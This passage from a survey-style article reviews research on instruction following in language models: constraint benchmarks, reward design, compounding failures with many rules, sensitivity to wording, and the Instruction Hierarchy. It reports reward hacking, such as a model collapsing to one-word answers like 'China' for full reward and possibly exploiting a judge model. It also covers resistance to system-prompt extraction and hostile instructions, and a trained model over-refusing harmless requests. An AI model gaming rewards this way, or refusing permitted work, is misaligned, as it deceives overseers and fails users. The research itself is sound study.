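Replaying failures, even without HiR's selection rule, accounted for more than half of HiR's lead over the average reward on IFEval and exactly half on IFBench. The selection rule accounted for the rest. The average reward did slightly better than the all-or-nothing reward here, despite the ambiguity that Zhang, Yao and colleagues describe. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with HiR scored 40.5 on IFBench, about the same as GPT-4.1.

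DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the soft constraints in both training and testing. A model that learned to exploit this judge's errors would also have scored well on the tests, so the gains on FollowBench are less certain than those on the two benchmarks scored by programs. HiR's reward doesn't check whether the model did the task either. Scores on mathematics and science questions barely changed, but Zhang, Yao and colleagues did not measure the quality of answers to ordinary requests, which over-optimisation had harmed.

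### Putting the task into the reward

LIFT, the document-writing benchmark that Goldstein and colleagues released in October 2026, addresses this gap. Most of its prompts supply an outline. In one example, the section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the event's origins. A judge model decides whether the section meets the last requirement, which concerns content. When a prompt has an outline, following it counts for 10% of the score and all other constraints count for 90%. A model that meets every format constraint but writes nothing about the topic therefore loses much of the score.

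The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on LIFT's training set and on IFTrain. With IFTrain, the median length of the model's answers to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of its answers scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with fewer than 30 words. When asked for a chapter of alternative history about the Chinese revolution of 1911 in which no word appears more than four times, it answered "China" and received full reward. With LIFT's training set, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and the model gave no high-scoring answers under 30 words.

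| Benchmark | Before | IFTrain | LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT's own test | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that training on LIFT slightly improved scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench while training on IFTrain slightly lowered them, but these differences are small enough to be chance. Training on LIFT raised the score on its own test by 40 points and on the other four by about 1 point or less, so what the model learned hardly carried over to other kinds of prompt. It did keep the model from collapsing into one-word answers. The model trained on IFTrain did collapse in this way, but still gained 16 points on IFBench.

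The comparison is also somewhat unfair to IFTrain, because Goldstein and colleagues gave almost no reward unless an answer met every constraint, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues added up the rewards. The two training sets also differ in their topics. To reduce the differences, Goldstein and colleagues trained on LIFT prompts without outlines, which look more like IFTrain's, and again the answers did not get shorter. This supports their explanation that content constraints prevent the collapse. Enforcing those constraints requires an accurate judge, however, and Gemma 4 31B, the judge they used for the benchmark, had accepted more than half of the broken constraints when they checked it against human labels.

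### From word limits to tone

The clearest test of whether hard constraints teach soft ones is to train on hard constraints alone. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* did this in 2026 with DPO. It alters one constraint in an instruction, for example from "at most 50 words" to "at most 100 words", and builds pairs from answers that satisfy one version but not the other. Programs check all the constraints. The scores are the share of instructions with every constraint met, and FollowBench, which uses a judge, includes style and situation:

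| Model and test | Before | Trained on IFEval's constraints | Trained on IFTrain's constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 71.2 | 90.7 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | 26.5 | 32.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FollowBench | 50.9 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 80.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFBench | 22.5 | 36.4 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FollowBench | 51.5 | 55.1 | 57.2 |

Training on IFEval's constraints helped Qwen far more on new prompts with the same types of constraints than on IFBench's unfamiliar constraints. Llama gained more on IFBench, partly because it had less room to improve on IFEval. All four training runs raised FollowBench scores, by 3.6 to 6.6 points. AutoIF's training data, which also relied on constraints that programs can check, raised FollowBench scores by about 4 to 6 points for Qwen2 and the larger Llama 3 model. Some of these FollowBench gains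 may come from its format constraints, which resemble the ones in training.

VerIF's experiments suggest the opposite. When programs checked only the hard constraints, the Tülu model improved by 6.3 points on IFEval but lost 4 on CFBench. Its training prompts also contained many soft constraints, which the model could ignore without losing reward. When QwQ was added to check these, the 4-point loss on CFBench became a 9-point gain. The DPO experiment, by contrast, rewarded every constraint it had altered. Training on word limits can therefore help a model slightly with instructions about tone and style, but it can also teach the model to ignore such instructions if they appear in the training prompts and nothing checks them.

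## What happens when a prompt contains many instructions?

Suppose someone asks for a product description with ten constraints, and the model meets each of them 95% of the time. If missing one constraint makes it no more or less likely to miss another, the model meets all ten in 0.95¹⁰ of its answers, or about 60%. In general, if pᵢ is the chance that the model meets constraint i, the product rule gives:

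$$P(\text{all } n \text{ met})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

| Constraints | Each met 90% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 1% | 13% | 67% |
| 80 | 0.02% | 2% | 45% |

A model can therefore have high constraint-level accuracy and still fail most long prompts. A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time would complete an average EIFBENCH item, which has 74 constraints, only about 2% of the time.

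This calculation assumes that failures are independent. It also assumes, wrongly, that a constraint is as easy to meet alongside others as it is alone.

### Testing the product rule

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces two benchmarks. ManyIFEval takes 216 requests from IFEval and adds one to ten compatible constraints to each, all of which a program can check. StyleMBPP adds up to six style rules to 500 short Python problems. The task stays the same as the constraints increase, so a harder task can't explain a lower score. But in IFEval itself, prompts with three constraints also set different tasks from prompts with one.

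All ten models satisfied the full list less often as it grew. For six of them, Harada and colleagues compared the results with the product rule, using success rates for each constraint measured first alone and then in prompts of the same length. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Prompts | Rates measured alone | Rates measured with the other constraints |
|---|---|---|
| ManyIFEval, 5 constraints | 21 | 4 |
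| ManyIFEval, 10 constraints | 34 | 2 |
| StyleMBPP, 3 constraints | 15 | 5 |
| StyleMBPP, 6 constraints | 31 | 1 |

Failures were close to independent, but models met each constraint less often when the prompt contained others. Multiplying the success rates for individual constraints is therefore accurate only if those rates are measured on the long prompts themselves, which makes the method little use for prediction. Results from short prompts are also a poor guide to long ones. Harada and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used only the number of constraints. It predicted success at ten constraints to within 3 points when fitted on prompts with up to nine, but was off by 15 points when fitted on prompts with up to five.

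Some of the decline comes from particular constraints. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length in 99% of programs when that was the only style rule and in 20% when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. A likely cause is another rule, which asks for an MIT License notice. The notice has long sentences, so a model that copies it without line breaks will exceed the limit.

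The programs passed their tests about as often with six style rules as with one. Qi and colleagues saw much larger losses in programming, but their constraints also covered the method and structure of the solution, which interfere with the algorithm more than a rule about line length does.

Harada and colleagues also show that scoring answers with a judge model can hide much of the decline. With ten constraints, GPT-4o rated 65.7% of answers fully compliant, while the checking programs passed 21.3%.

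### Up to 500 keywords

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, went much further with a simpler constraint. Their benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words. They tested 20 models from seven providers and found three shapes of decline:

- **Threshold:** the model is nearly perfect up to a certain number of keywords, then becomes worse and less stable. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved this way.
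- **Linear:** accuracy falls steadily, as with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.
- **Exponential:** accuracy drops quickly at first and then more slowly, as with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout.

When asked to write a report containing 500 specified words, the best model included 68% of them. This is constraint-level accuracy, which counts each word separately, and no model at that level would produce a report with all 500. When many words were required, the models' errors were mostly omissions rather than altered forms of the words.

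The 68% figure is now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a 2026 rerun of the test and claims a tenfold improvement within about a year. This is a software vendor's blog post, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation.

### A sharp threshold or a gradual decline?

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types that programs could check. It reported a "phase transition", a physics term for an abrupt change such as freezing. With eight constraints, the models met about 41% of the individual constraints but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of answers. The share of answers that met every constraint first fell below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the best performer, at six for Claude 4.7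 Opus, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

In the curve that Vasileva fits to the data, each extra constraint cuts the share of fully compliant answers by roughly 31%, about the same proportion at the second constraint as at the seventh. Constraint-level accuracy falls by about 8% of its value each time. The decline is mostly multiplicative, and Vasileva also attributes the collapse to the accumulation of separate failures. "Phase transition" is therefore a misleading name, since the results don't show an abrupt change and the 50% line is a convention.

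The claim that failures are nearly independent is also less well supported here than in the work of Harada and colleagues. If every model met every constraint 41% of the time and failures were independent, only 0.08% of answers would meet all eight. The reported figure is about 70 times higher. Averaging strong models with weak ones, and easy constraints with hard ones, explains some of this gap. But failures also cluster within answers. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and a refusal breaks most of the constraints at once.

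The abstract's limit of five or six constraints doesn't carry over to ordinary requests. Some of the constraints are closer to puzzles, such as writing a sentence that correctly reports its own word count, and the models met a single constraint only 70.7% of the time. If a model met each constraint 95% of the time, the product rule would predict that it could meet up to 13 at once more than half the time. The results also depend on the output limit. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit was raised from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

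Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a July preprint without peer review, tested longer lists on five models. Each prompt asked for a short essay and set five fixed rules, including a range for the word count and an exact closing sentence. The remaining rules required or banned particular words. These are the shares of answers that followed every rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
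|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The near-zero scores at 80 rules, which Eliav calls a "hard floor", can occur without a threshold, because a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would answer fewer than 2% of prompts perfectly. The decline before that is more informative. If failures are independent, Claude Sonnet 5's score with ten rules implies that it followed each one about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have answered 77% of the 40-rule prompts perfectly, but it scored 23.8%, which implies about 96.5% per rule. This drop of about three percentage points would be easy to overlook in constraint-level accuracy, but it accounts for most of the failures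 at 40 rules.

The format of the list mattered little. Eliav wrote the same rules in Markdown (a simple markup for headings and bullets), plain text, prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose share of rules followed was 18 percentage points lower with prose than with plain text when the prompt had 40 rules. In many of the affected answers, the model wrote part of what looked like its own check of the rules instead of the essay.

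*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tried to remove the differences between constraints by making every rule a replacement of one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules are equally simple and don't interact. Across 642,430 replacements by GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell smoothly as the number of rules grew. The model made 95% of replacements correctly with up to about 37 or 38 rules, but with only 18 or 19 when the words to be replaced were packed as densely as possible. These limits depend on the choice of 95% as the cut-off, and they come from one small model released in 2024.

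These studies suggest that the rate at which models meet each constraint declines gradually as constraints are added. The share of fully compliant answers falls steeply because an answer must meet every constraint, so the individual rates multiply. The best evidence for a real threshold is still from IFScale, where the share of individual constraints met by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro itself dropped after a long flat stretch. It is unclear whether newer reasoning models have the same kind of threshold at a higher number of constraints, or whether it appears with constraints other than keywords.

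### Constraints that pull against each other

A longer list of instructions gives a model more chances to fail and makes it more likely that two constraints are hard to satisfy together. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, call such a pair a soft conflict and give the example of a request for at least 300 words in which no word appears twice. Soft conflicts are usually created by accident by whoever writes the list, unlike disagreements between a developer's instructions and a user's.

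The ScaledIF benchmark has 538 requests with two to ten constraints each. It excludes direct contradictions, such as requiring and banning the same word. Llama 3.3 70B met 88% of constraints when a request had two and 66% when it had ten.

To measure tension, Elder and colleagues took every pair of constraints in a prompt, gave the model the request with only those two, and recorded the share of answers that missed at least one. Calling this share cᵢⱼ, the conflict score of a prompt with k constraints is:

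$$\text{conflict}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\neq j}c_{ij}$$

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the score equals the average cᵢⱼ multiplied by k − 1. The third row of the table removes that factor:

| Constraints (k) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conflict score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| Score divided by k − 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
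| Correlation with constraints met after rewriting | −0.79 | −0.63 | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.37 |

The score rises with the length of the list only because a longer list contains more pairs of instructions. The average pair is no harder in a list of ten than in a list of two. Elder and colleagues nevertheless take the rising score as a sign that conflict partly explains the decline.

The score also counts a failure as conflict when one of the constraints is just hard to meet. If Llama meets 88% of the constraints in two-constraint prompts and its failures are independent, it should miss at least one constraint in 23% of answers (1 − 0.88²). The measured score is almost exactly that, so the average shows no sign of conflict beyond ordinary failure. The score does rise when constraints really contradict each other, since with ten constraints it was 18% higher when the researchers skipped their filter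 for contradictions. A better measure would subtract the failures expected from each constraint alone.

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* looks for specific pairs of constraints that conflict. Its 4,000 prompts ask for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts, with 1 to 20 constraints drawn from a set of 21. For nearly all of the seven models tested, using a given set of keywords was negatively correlated with reaching a target level of readability (−0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral 8x7B). A likely explanation is that long product terms lower a readability score that depends on word length.

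Its strongest positive correlation is much less convincing. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language correlated at 0.87. But the model failed each of these constraints in only about 0.1% of answers, so the correlation is based on a handful of texts.

Vasileva found that constraints rarely compete with each other. Among 601 pairs, only one had a negative correlation stronger than −0.05. The strongest positive correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that counts sentences. However, a program had already filtered out incompatible combinations, rejecting about 98% of candidate lists with 12 constraints. People who add rules to a prompt over several months have no such filter, so constraints probably compete more in their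 prompts than in this benchmark.

### Does the order matter?

The evidence is inconsistent on whether an instruction's position in the list affects how well models follow it. Elder and colleagues found no regular pattern across models, and Vasileva found almost no correlation between a constraint's position and success in following it. Both used short lists, with at most 10 and 12 constraints respectively. Kutomanov's review reports that on IFScale, models missed late keywords noticeably more often than early ones when the list contained 150 to 200 keywords. At the highest counts, the errors were again spread evenly over the list.

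*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* reports that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on late ones. The method exaggerates the advantage for early constraints because success at position 1 is averaged over prompts of every length, while success at position 15 comes only from prompts with at least 15 constraints, which are harder overall. A model that followed early and late constraints equally well within each prompt could therefore still appear to do better on early ones. This bias can't explain why Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on late constraints, because it lowers measured success at late positions.

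The effect of putting the whole list in the user's message instead of the system prompt also varied by model. With 160 rules, Eliav found that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 6.6 percentage points more of them when they were in the user's message, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 8.7 points fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. Developers who want to improve compliance by moving the list therefore have to test it on the model they use.

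### What helps, and what it costs

Reasoning seems to help with long lists of instructions. Harada and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3, and o3-mini better than GPT-4o. R1 went through the constraints one at a time in its reasoning. Li and colleagues found that reasoning hurt performance on IFEval and ComplexBench, so the benefit may depend on whether the model uses its reasoning to check the list. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, the performance of the smaller reasoning models dropped more sharply than that of the other models beyond 15 constraints.

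Vasileva told three models to plan before answering and found no consistent improvement over prompts of the same length that didn't ask for a plan. Having the model check and revise its answer, or generating five answers and keeping any that passed, let it handle one or two more constraints. The gain from generating five answers was only about two fifths of what five independent attempts would have given, because the model tended to fail the same prompts again.

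Repeating the constraints at the end of the prompt adds some text but doesn't require the model to generate extra answers. The review by Kutomanov describes experiments by Mittal in which this often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%. The same review reports that models did better when the harder constraints came first, though using this order requires knowing which constraints are harder for the model.

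Elder and colleagues tested several ways of correcting a model's answer. In the simplest, a judge model lists the broken constraints and the model rewrites the answer once. In the most effective practical method, the model produces five rewrites and the judge picks the one that appears to meet the most constraints. This raised constraint-level accuracy by up to 7 percentage points with two constraints and up to 4 with ten, where Llama 3.3 70B rose from 66% to 70%. Writing five answers from scratch took slightly less computation than five rewrites but helped less.

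By that description, the five-version method takes about eleven model calls (the first answer, five rewrites and five judgements), while an ordinary answer takes one. The user also has to wait for the corrections. Rewriting can also damage the content. With ten constraints, seven of the 538 rewritten answers no longer addressed the request, in addition to 20 that had not addressed it before rewriting.

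The judge limits the gain because it assessed compliance correctly only 73% of the time. When Elder and colleagues used IFEval's programs to choose among the rewrites, accuracy with ten constraints reached 75%, but programs can check only hard constraints. If the model met each constraint 75% of the time and failures were independent, only about 6% of answers would meet all ten, compared with 3% when the judge chooses and 2% without rewriting.

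## Does a model follow the same instruction every time?

A model can follow an instruction one time and fail to follow it another time for several reasons. The software may produce a different answer to the same prompt. Someone may also reword the request or change a detail, such as raising a word limit from 600 to 610.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because of how software turns its probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones.

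### Rewriting an instruction until it works

In their survey, Lou and colleagues report that even a small edit to an instruction, such as a paraphrase or a single replaced word, can greatly change a model's performance. Most of the studies behind this claim date from 2020 to 2023. They call the usual remedy instruction engineering, which means rewording an instruction before using it. They advise rewriting the instruction until it works, but offer no standard rules because different models and tasks may need quite different wording. They also ask developers to release a manual with each instruction-tuned model.

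According to the survey, instruction tuning makes models more robust to small changes in an instruction but leaves them vulnerable to large ones. Models tuned on bare task names did poorly on instructions written in full sentences, and models tuned on paragraph-length instructions did worse when researchers shortened these to a sentence.

Rewriting an instruction until it works can mislead a developer who tests each version only once. If five wordings each succeed half the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one will succeed on its first try, and the developer may keep that wording although it is no better than the others. Finding a better wording requires running each one repeatedly on several inputs.

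### Ten versions of every IFEval prompt

In a pilot experiment on this kind of instability, Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of 10. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B fail many prompts. Results were least stable when prompts asked for "around" a number of words.

They then built IFEval++, which has 541 groups of ten prompts. Each group contains an original IFEval prompt and nine variants that a language model wrote, three by each of these methods:

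- **Rephrasing.** The variant makes the same request in other words.
- **Added constraint.** The variant includes an extra constraint that is compatible with the others. The program still checks only the original constraints.
- **Changed details.** The variant alters a setting, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". If the constraint has no setting, as with "answer in JSON", the variant changes the task.

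A second model, GPT-5 mini, looked for faulty variants. Its prompt included the code of the checking programs, so it could compare each variant's instructions with what the corresponding program would accept. In a test with 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, it caught 2,997.

The new metric, reliable@k, is 1 for a group if the answers to all k prompts pass and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{reliable@}k=\mathbb{I}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}\text{passed}(y_j)=k\Big)$$

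An answer passes a prompt only if it meets every constraint under IFEval's strict checking. The benchmark score is the average over all groups.

Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models with greedy decoding. GPT-5 came first with a reliable@10 of 78.4%. Llama 3.3 70B was the best open model at 71.0%, and only four proprietary models scored higher. Its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 57.1%. The ranking differs from IFEval's. For example, Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the open models on IFEval and 7th on reliable@10.

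The paper emphasises the relative drop from the IFEval score, which is 18.3% for GPT-5 and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest model. Every group includes its original prompt, so the drop is the share of passed original prompts for which the model failed at least one of the nine variants. GPT-5 passed 519 original prompts and failed at least one variant for 95 of them.

### Are the failures spread out or concentrated?

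A model that follows instructions inconsistently will score lower when it must pass all ten prompts in a group than when it is scored on one. Llama 3.3 70B scores 92.1% on IFEval. If it passed each prompt independently with that probability, it would pass all ten in about 44% of groups (0.921¹⁰). If it passed every prompt in some groups and failed every prompt in the rest, its score would stay at 92.1%. Its actual score of 71.0% lies between these figures, so its failures are partly concentrated in certain groups.

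The same paper also reports a test in which four models answered each original IFEval prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. The share of prompts passed all ten times is known as pass^10:

| Model | IFEval | Expected if ten results were independent | Same prompt ten times | Ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 66% | Not reported | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 44% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
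| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 27% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 20% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 4% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 0.4% | Not reported | 22.2% |

Sampling the same prompt again lowers Llama's score by 6.5 points, while changing the request lowers it by 21.1. A developer who runs one prompt ten times and gets ten good answers has therefore tested only a small part of what can go wrong.

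The comparison with chance assumes the variants are as hard as the originals. If they are harder, the expected figure is below 44% and the failures are more concentrated than they seem. Easier variants could explain the result only if Llama passed about 97% of them, which is unlikely because a third of them contain an extra constraint.

Faulty variants could also lower the scores. If 1% of the variants were impossible to pass and these were spread evenly, about 9% of groups would contain one. GPT-5's score shows that at least 78.4% of groups can be passed, but not whether the others can. The test of the fault-finding model is reassuring, although flaws that researchers plant may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

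### Which changes do the most damage

The paper also scores each original together with only the three variants from one method:

| Model | Original alone | With rephrasings | With added constraints | With changed details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% |

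Rephrasing hurt all four models the least. Adding a constraint made them miss the original ones more often, as Harada and colleagues also found. Some of the losses in the last column reflect a harder request rather than an inconsistent model, because "around 450 words" is a narrower target than "at least 400 words".

How consistently models follow an instruction also depends on the constraint. On average, six models included a required title in 99.1% of all versions and passed every version in 96.0% of groups. When the models had to write only in capitals, these figures were 79.7% and 38.7%.

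The clearest example of scattered failures is JSON output. GPT-4.1 passed 95.3% of the prompts that required JSON but only 52.9% of the groups. There were 17 such groups, so the model failed eight prompts, each in a different group. Testing one version of each request would probably have missed most of these failures.

### Eight ways to ask for eight words

Rephrasing in IFEval++ covers the whole prompt, so it can't show which part of the wording matters. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed only the sentence that states the constraint. They describe their audit as part of the research on prompt sensitivity, which includes ProSA (Zhuo and colleagues, 2024).

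The audit has 100 short factual tasks, such as naming the largest planet, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models answered every prompt three times, and a program counted the words. The main results leave out two Gemini models, whose saved answers were only about three words long whatever the prompt asked for, possibly because of a fault in how the researchers collected them. These are the averages for the other eleven. The researchers ran the plain wording in both batches:

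| Wording | Batch | Correct length |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | First | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | First | 50.1% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | First | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | First | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | First | 28.9% |
| Answer using exactly N words | Second | 49.2% |
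| Your answer should have no length other than N words | Second | 36.9% |
| Use no word count except N | Second | 18.7% |

The two results for the plain wording are almost identical, so chance can't explain the large differences between wordings. A more serious objection is that the models may have misunderstood some wordings, since "Use no word count except N" is odd English. Five people judged whether six of the wordings required exactly N words. They answered yes at least 90% of the time for each, and always for the plain wording and for "no length other than N words". The models still did 12.2 points worse with "no length other than N words" than with the plain wording.

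Few people would write most of these sentences, so the result for an ordinary one is more useful. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" contains no negation, yet it lowered the average for nine models from 54.9% to 36.7%. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" did only slightly worse, at 33.8%, so negation alone doesn't explain the drop. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the length of the sentence and the late position of the number may be causes, but their wordings differ in several ways at once.

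The same models did badly with "avoid" when they had to use a keyword exactly once. Six of them succeeded in 77.4% of answers when the instruction was positive and 44.3% when it used "avoid". The drop came mostly from answers that left the keyword out. When the instruction set a range of 8 to 12 words, which allows some error, the drop was smaller, at 8.8 points.

For JSON, the "avoid" wording did better on average than the positive one, 20.6% against 13.1%. The difference comes mainly from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% to 55.0%, while DeepSeek Chat fell from 70.7% to 62.3% and the other four models almost always failed. This is weak evidence about JSON in general, but it shows that the same wording can help one model and hurt another.

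Wording can also change which model ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 led with the plain wording at 80.7%, but fell to 24.0% and fifth place with "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. Zhan and colleagues report that this wording reversed the order of 24.1% of model pairs. Some reversals would happen anyway, because several models have nearly equal scores. The order of 5 of 55 pairs (9.1%) changed between the two batches of the plain wording. Compared with that baseline, the most disruptive of the five wordings they compared still had a clear effect, but the mildest, which reversed 7.4% of pairs, had no visible effect on the ranking.

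### Remedies

The audit doesn't give a rule for writing better instructions. Short, positive wording was the safest choice for word counts on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with "Never use more or fewer than N words" (67.0%) than with the plain wording (58.3%). So the survey's advice to keep rewriting instructions still makes sense, though developers have to do it again for each model.

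If developers could predict failure, they could reject a bad wording before using it. Dong and colleagues tested three predictors on two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The prompt's perplexity did no better, at 0.50 to 0.53, which casts doubt on choosing instructions by the probability the model assigns them. A probe of the model's activations reached 0.76, which is useful but far from dependable.

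The system prompts also did little to improve a model's reliable@10. Telling a model that it was highly skilled at following instructions did not raise the score, and some prompts that described the user's interests and profession lowered it by up to 8.2%.

Training on varied wordings is an older idea. Lou and colleagues report that the many writing styles in P3 improved generalisation and partly compensated for smaller model size. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 6,623 further variants of IFEval's prompts, using answers from Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the checks. Qwen's reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to more than 45%, while the same amount of training on Alpaca lowered it slightly. DPO on the same prompts worked less well than ordinary fine-tuning.

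This gain is weak evidence that the model would improve on unfamiliar requests. The training variants came from the same 541 prompts as the test, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the model could have learned to handle these particular tasks.

More reasoning usually helped, especially for GPT-5 mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. The largest gains came from generating several answers to each prompt and keeping one that passed. With three answers per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both exceeded the 71.0% that Llama 3.3 70B reached with one. The benefit levelled off at about twelve answers.

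IFEval's own programs made the selection, so the method suits constraints that a program can check, such as valid JSON. For soft constraints, a judge model would have to make the selection, and in Elder and colleagues' experiments the judge's errors limited the gain.

### What a benchmark has to publish

A model can score 95% on IFEval by always failing the same 5% of prompts or by failing each prompt 5% of the time. To tell these apart, readers need the result for every version of every prompt on every run. They can then calculate the average accuracy, the share of prompts the model passed on every run and the share it passed in every version.

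Zhan and colleagues recommend publishing the average over all wordings, the result for the worst wording, the gap between best and worst, the direction of the errors and the stability of the ranking. Researchers also have to publish the exact list of wordings, because adding another wording can lower the worst result but never raise it. For the same reason, a reliable@10 score means little without the ten prompts. To show how many ranking reversals come from chance, researchers also need to repeat the run with unchanged wording.

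Results also depend on the temperature, the date and the exact model version. DeepSeek Chat gave the correct length in 36.3% and 34.0% of answers in the audit's two batches with the plain wording, but in 49.3% when the researchers ran the same wording again for their test of longer sentences. They had requested the model by a general name, "deepseek-chat", so the company may have replaced the model behind that name between runs.

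## What does a model do when instructions conflict with each other or with its habits?

Suppose a shop's system prompt tells its assistant to answer only in English, and a customer asks for an answer in French. No answer can satisfy both instructions, so the model needs a rule for whose instruction takes priority.

### An order of priority

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposes an order of priority for conflicting instructions. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier output, and last the text that tools return, such as web pages.

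A lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones is aligned, and the model should follow it. If the system prompt tells the model to act as a car salesman and the user asks for Spanish, the model should sell cars in Spanish. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper, or asks a harmless but unrelated question about fluid dynamics, the instruction is misaligned. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can and otherwise refuse.

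The researchers generated a different kind of training data for each case:

- **Aligned instructions.** A language model splits a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into its parts. The researchers place the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and train the model to give the answer that the whole request would have received.
- **Misaligned instructions.** The researchers train the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

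This is also a response to adversarial instructions, which the survey by Lou and colleagues lists as an open problem. Someone with no authority over a model can write text intended to make it act against its developer or user. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and any retrieved page as one text with markers between the parts, so it has to learn which parts to obey.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data. They report that its resistance to requests to reveal the system prompt improved by 63%, and its resistance to a type of attack absent from the training data improved by over 30%. The trained model also sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests, which the team expected to fix with more data.

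Their first version treats every instruction in a web page or tool output as misaligned. That is sensible for web search, but a coding assistant may need to follow the build instructions in a project's own files. The rule can't separate useful instructions from hostile ones when both come from the same source.

Later schemes have more levels. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec, which ranks the company's rules first, then developers' rules, then users' requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes training with five levels and a loss that reflects how serious each violation is. Another approach, instructional segment embedding, adds a signal to each token showing whether it came from the system prompt, the user or outside data.

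### Do models keep to the order?

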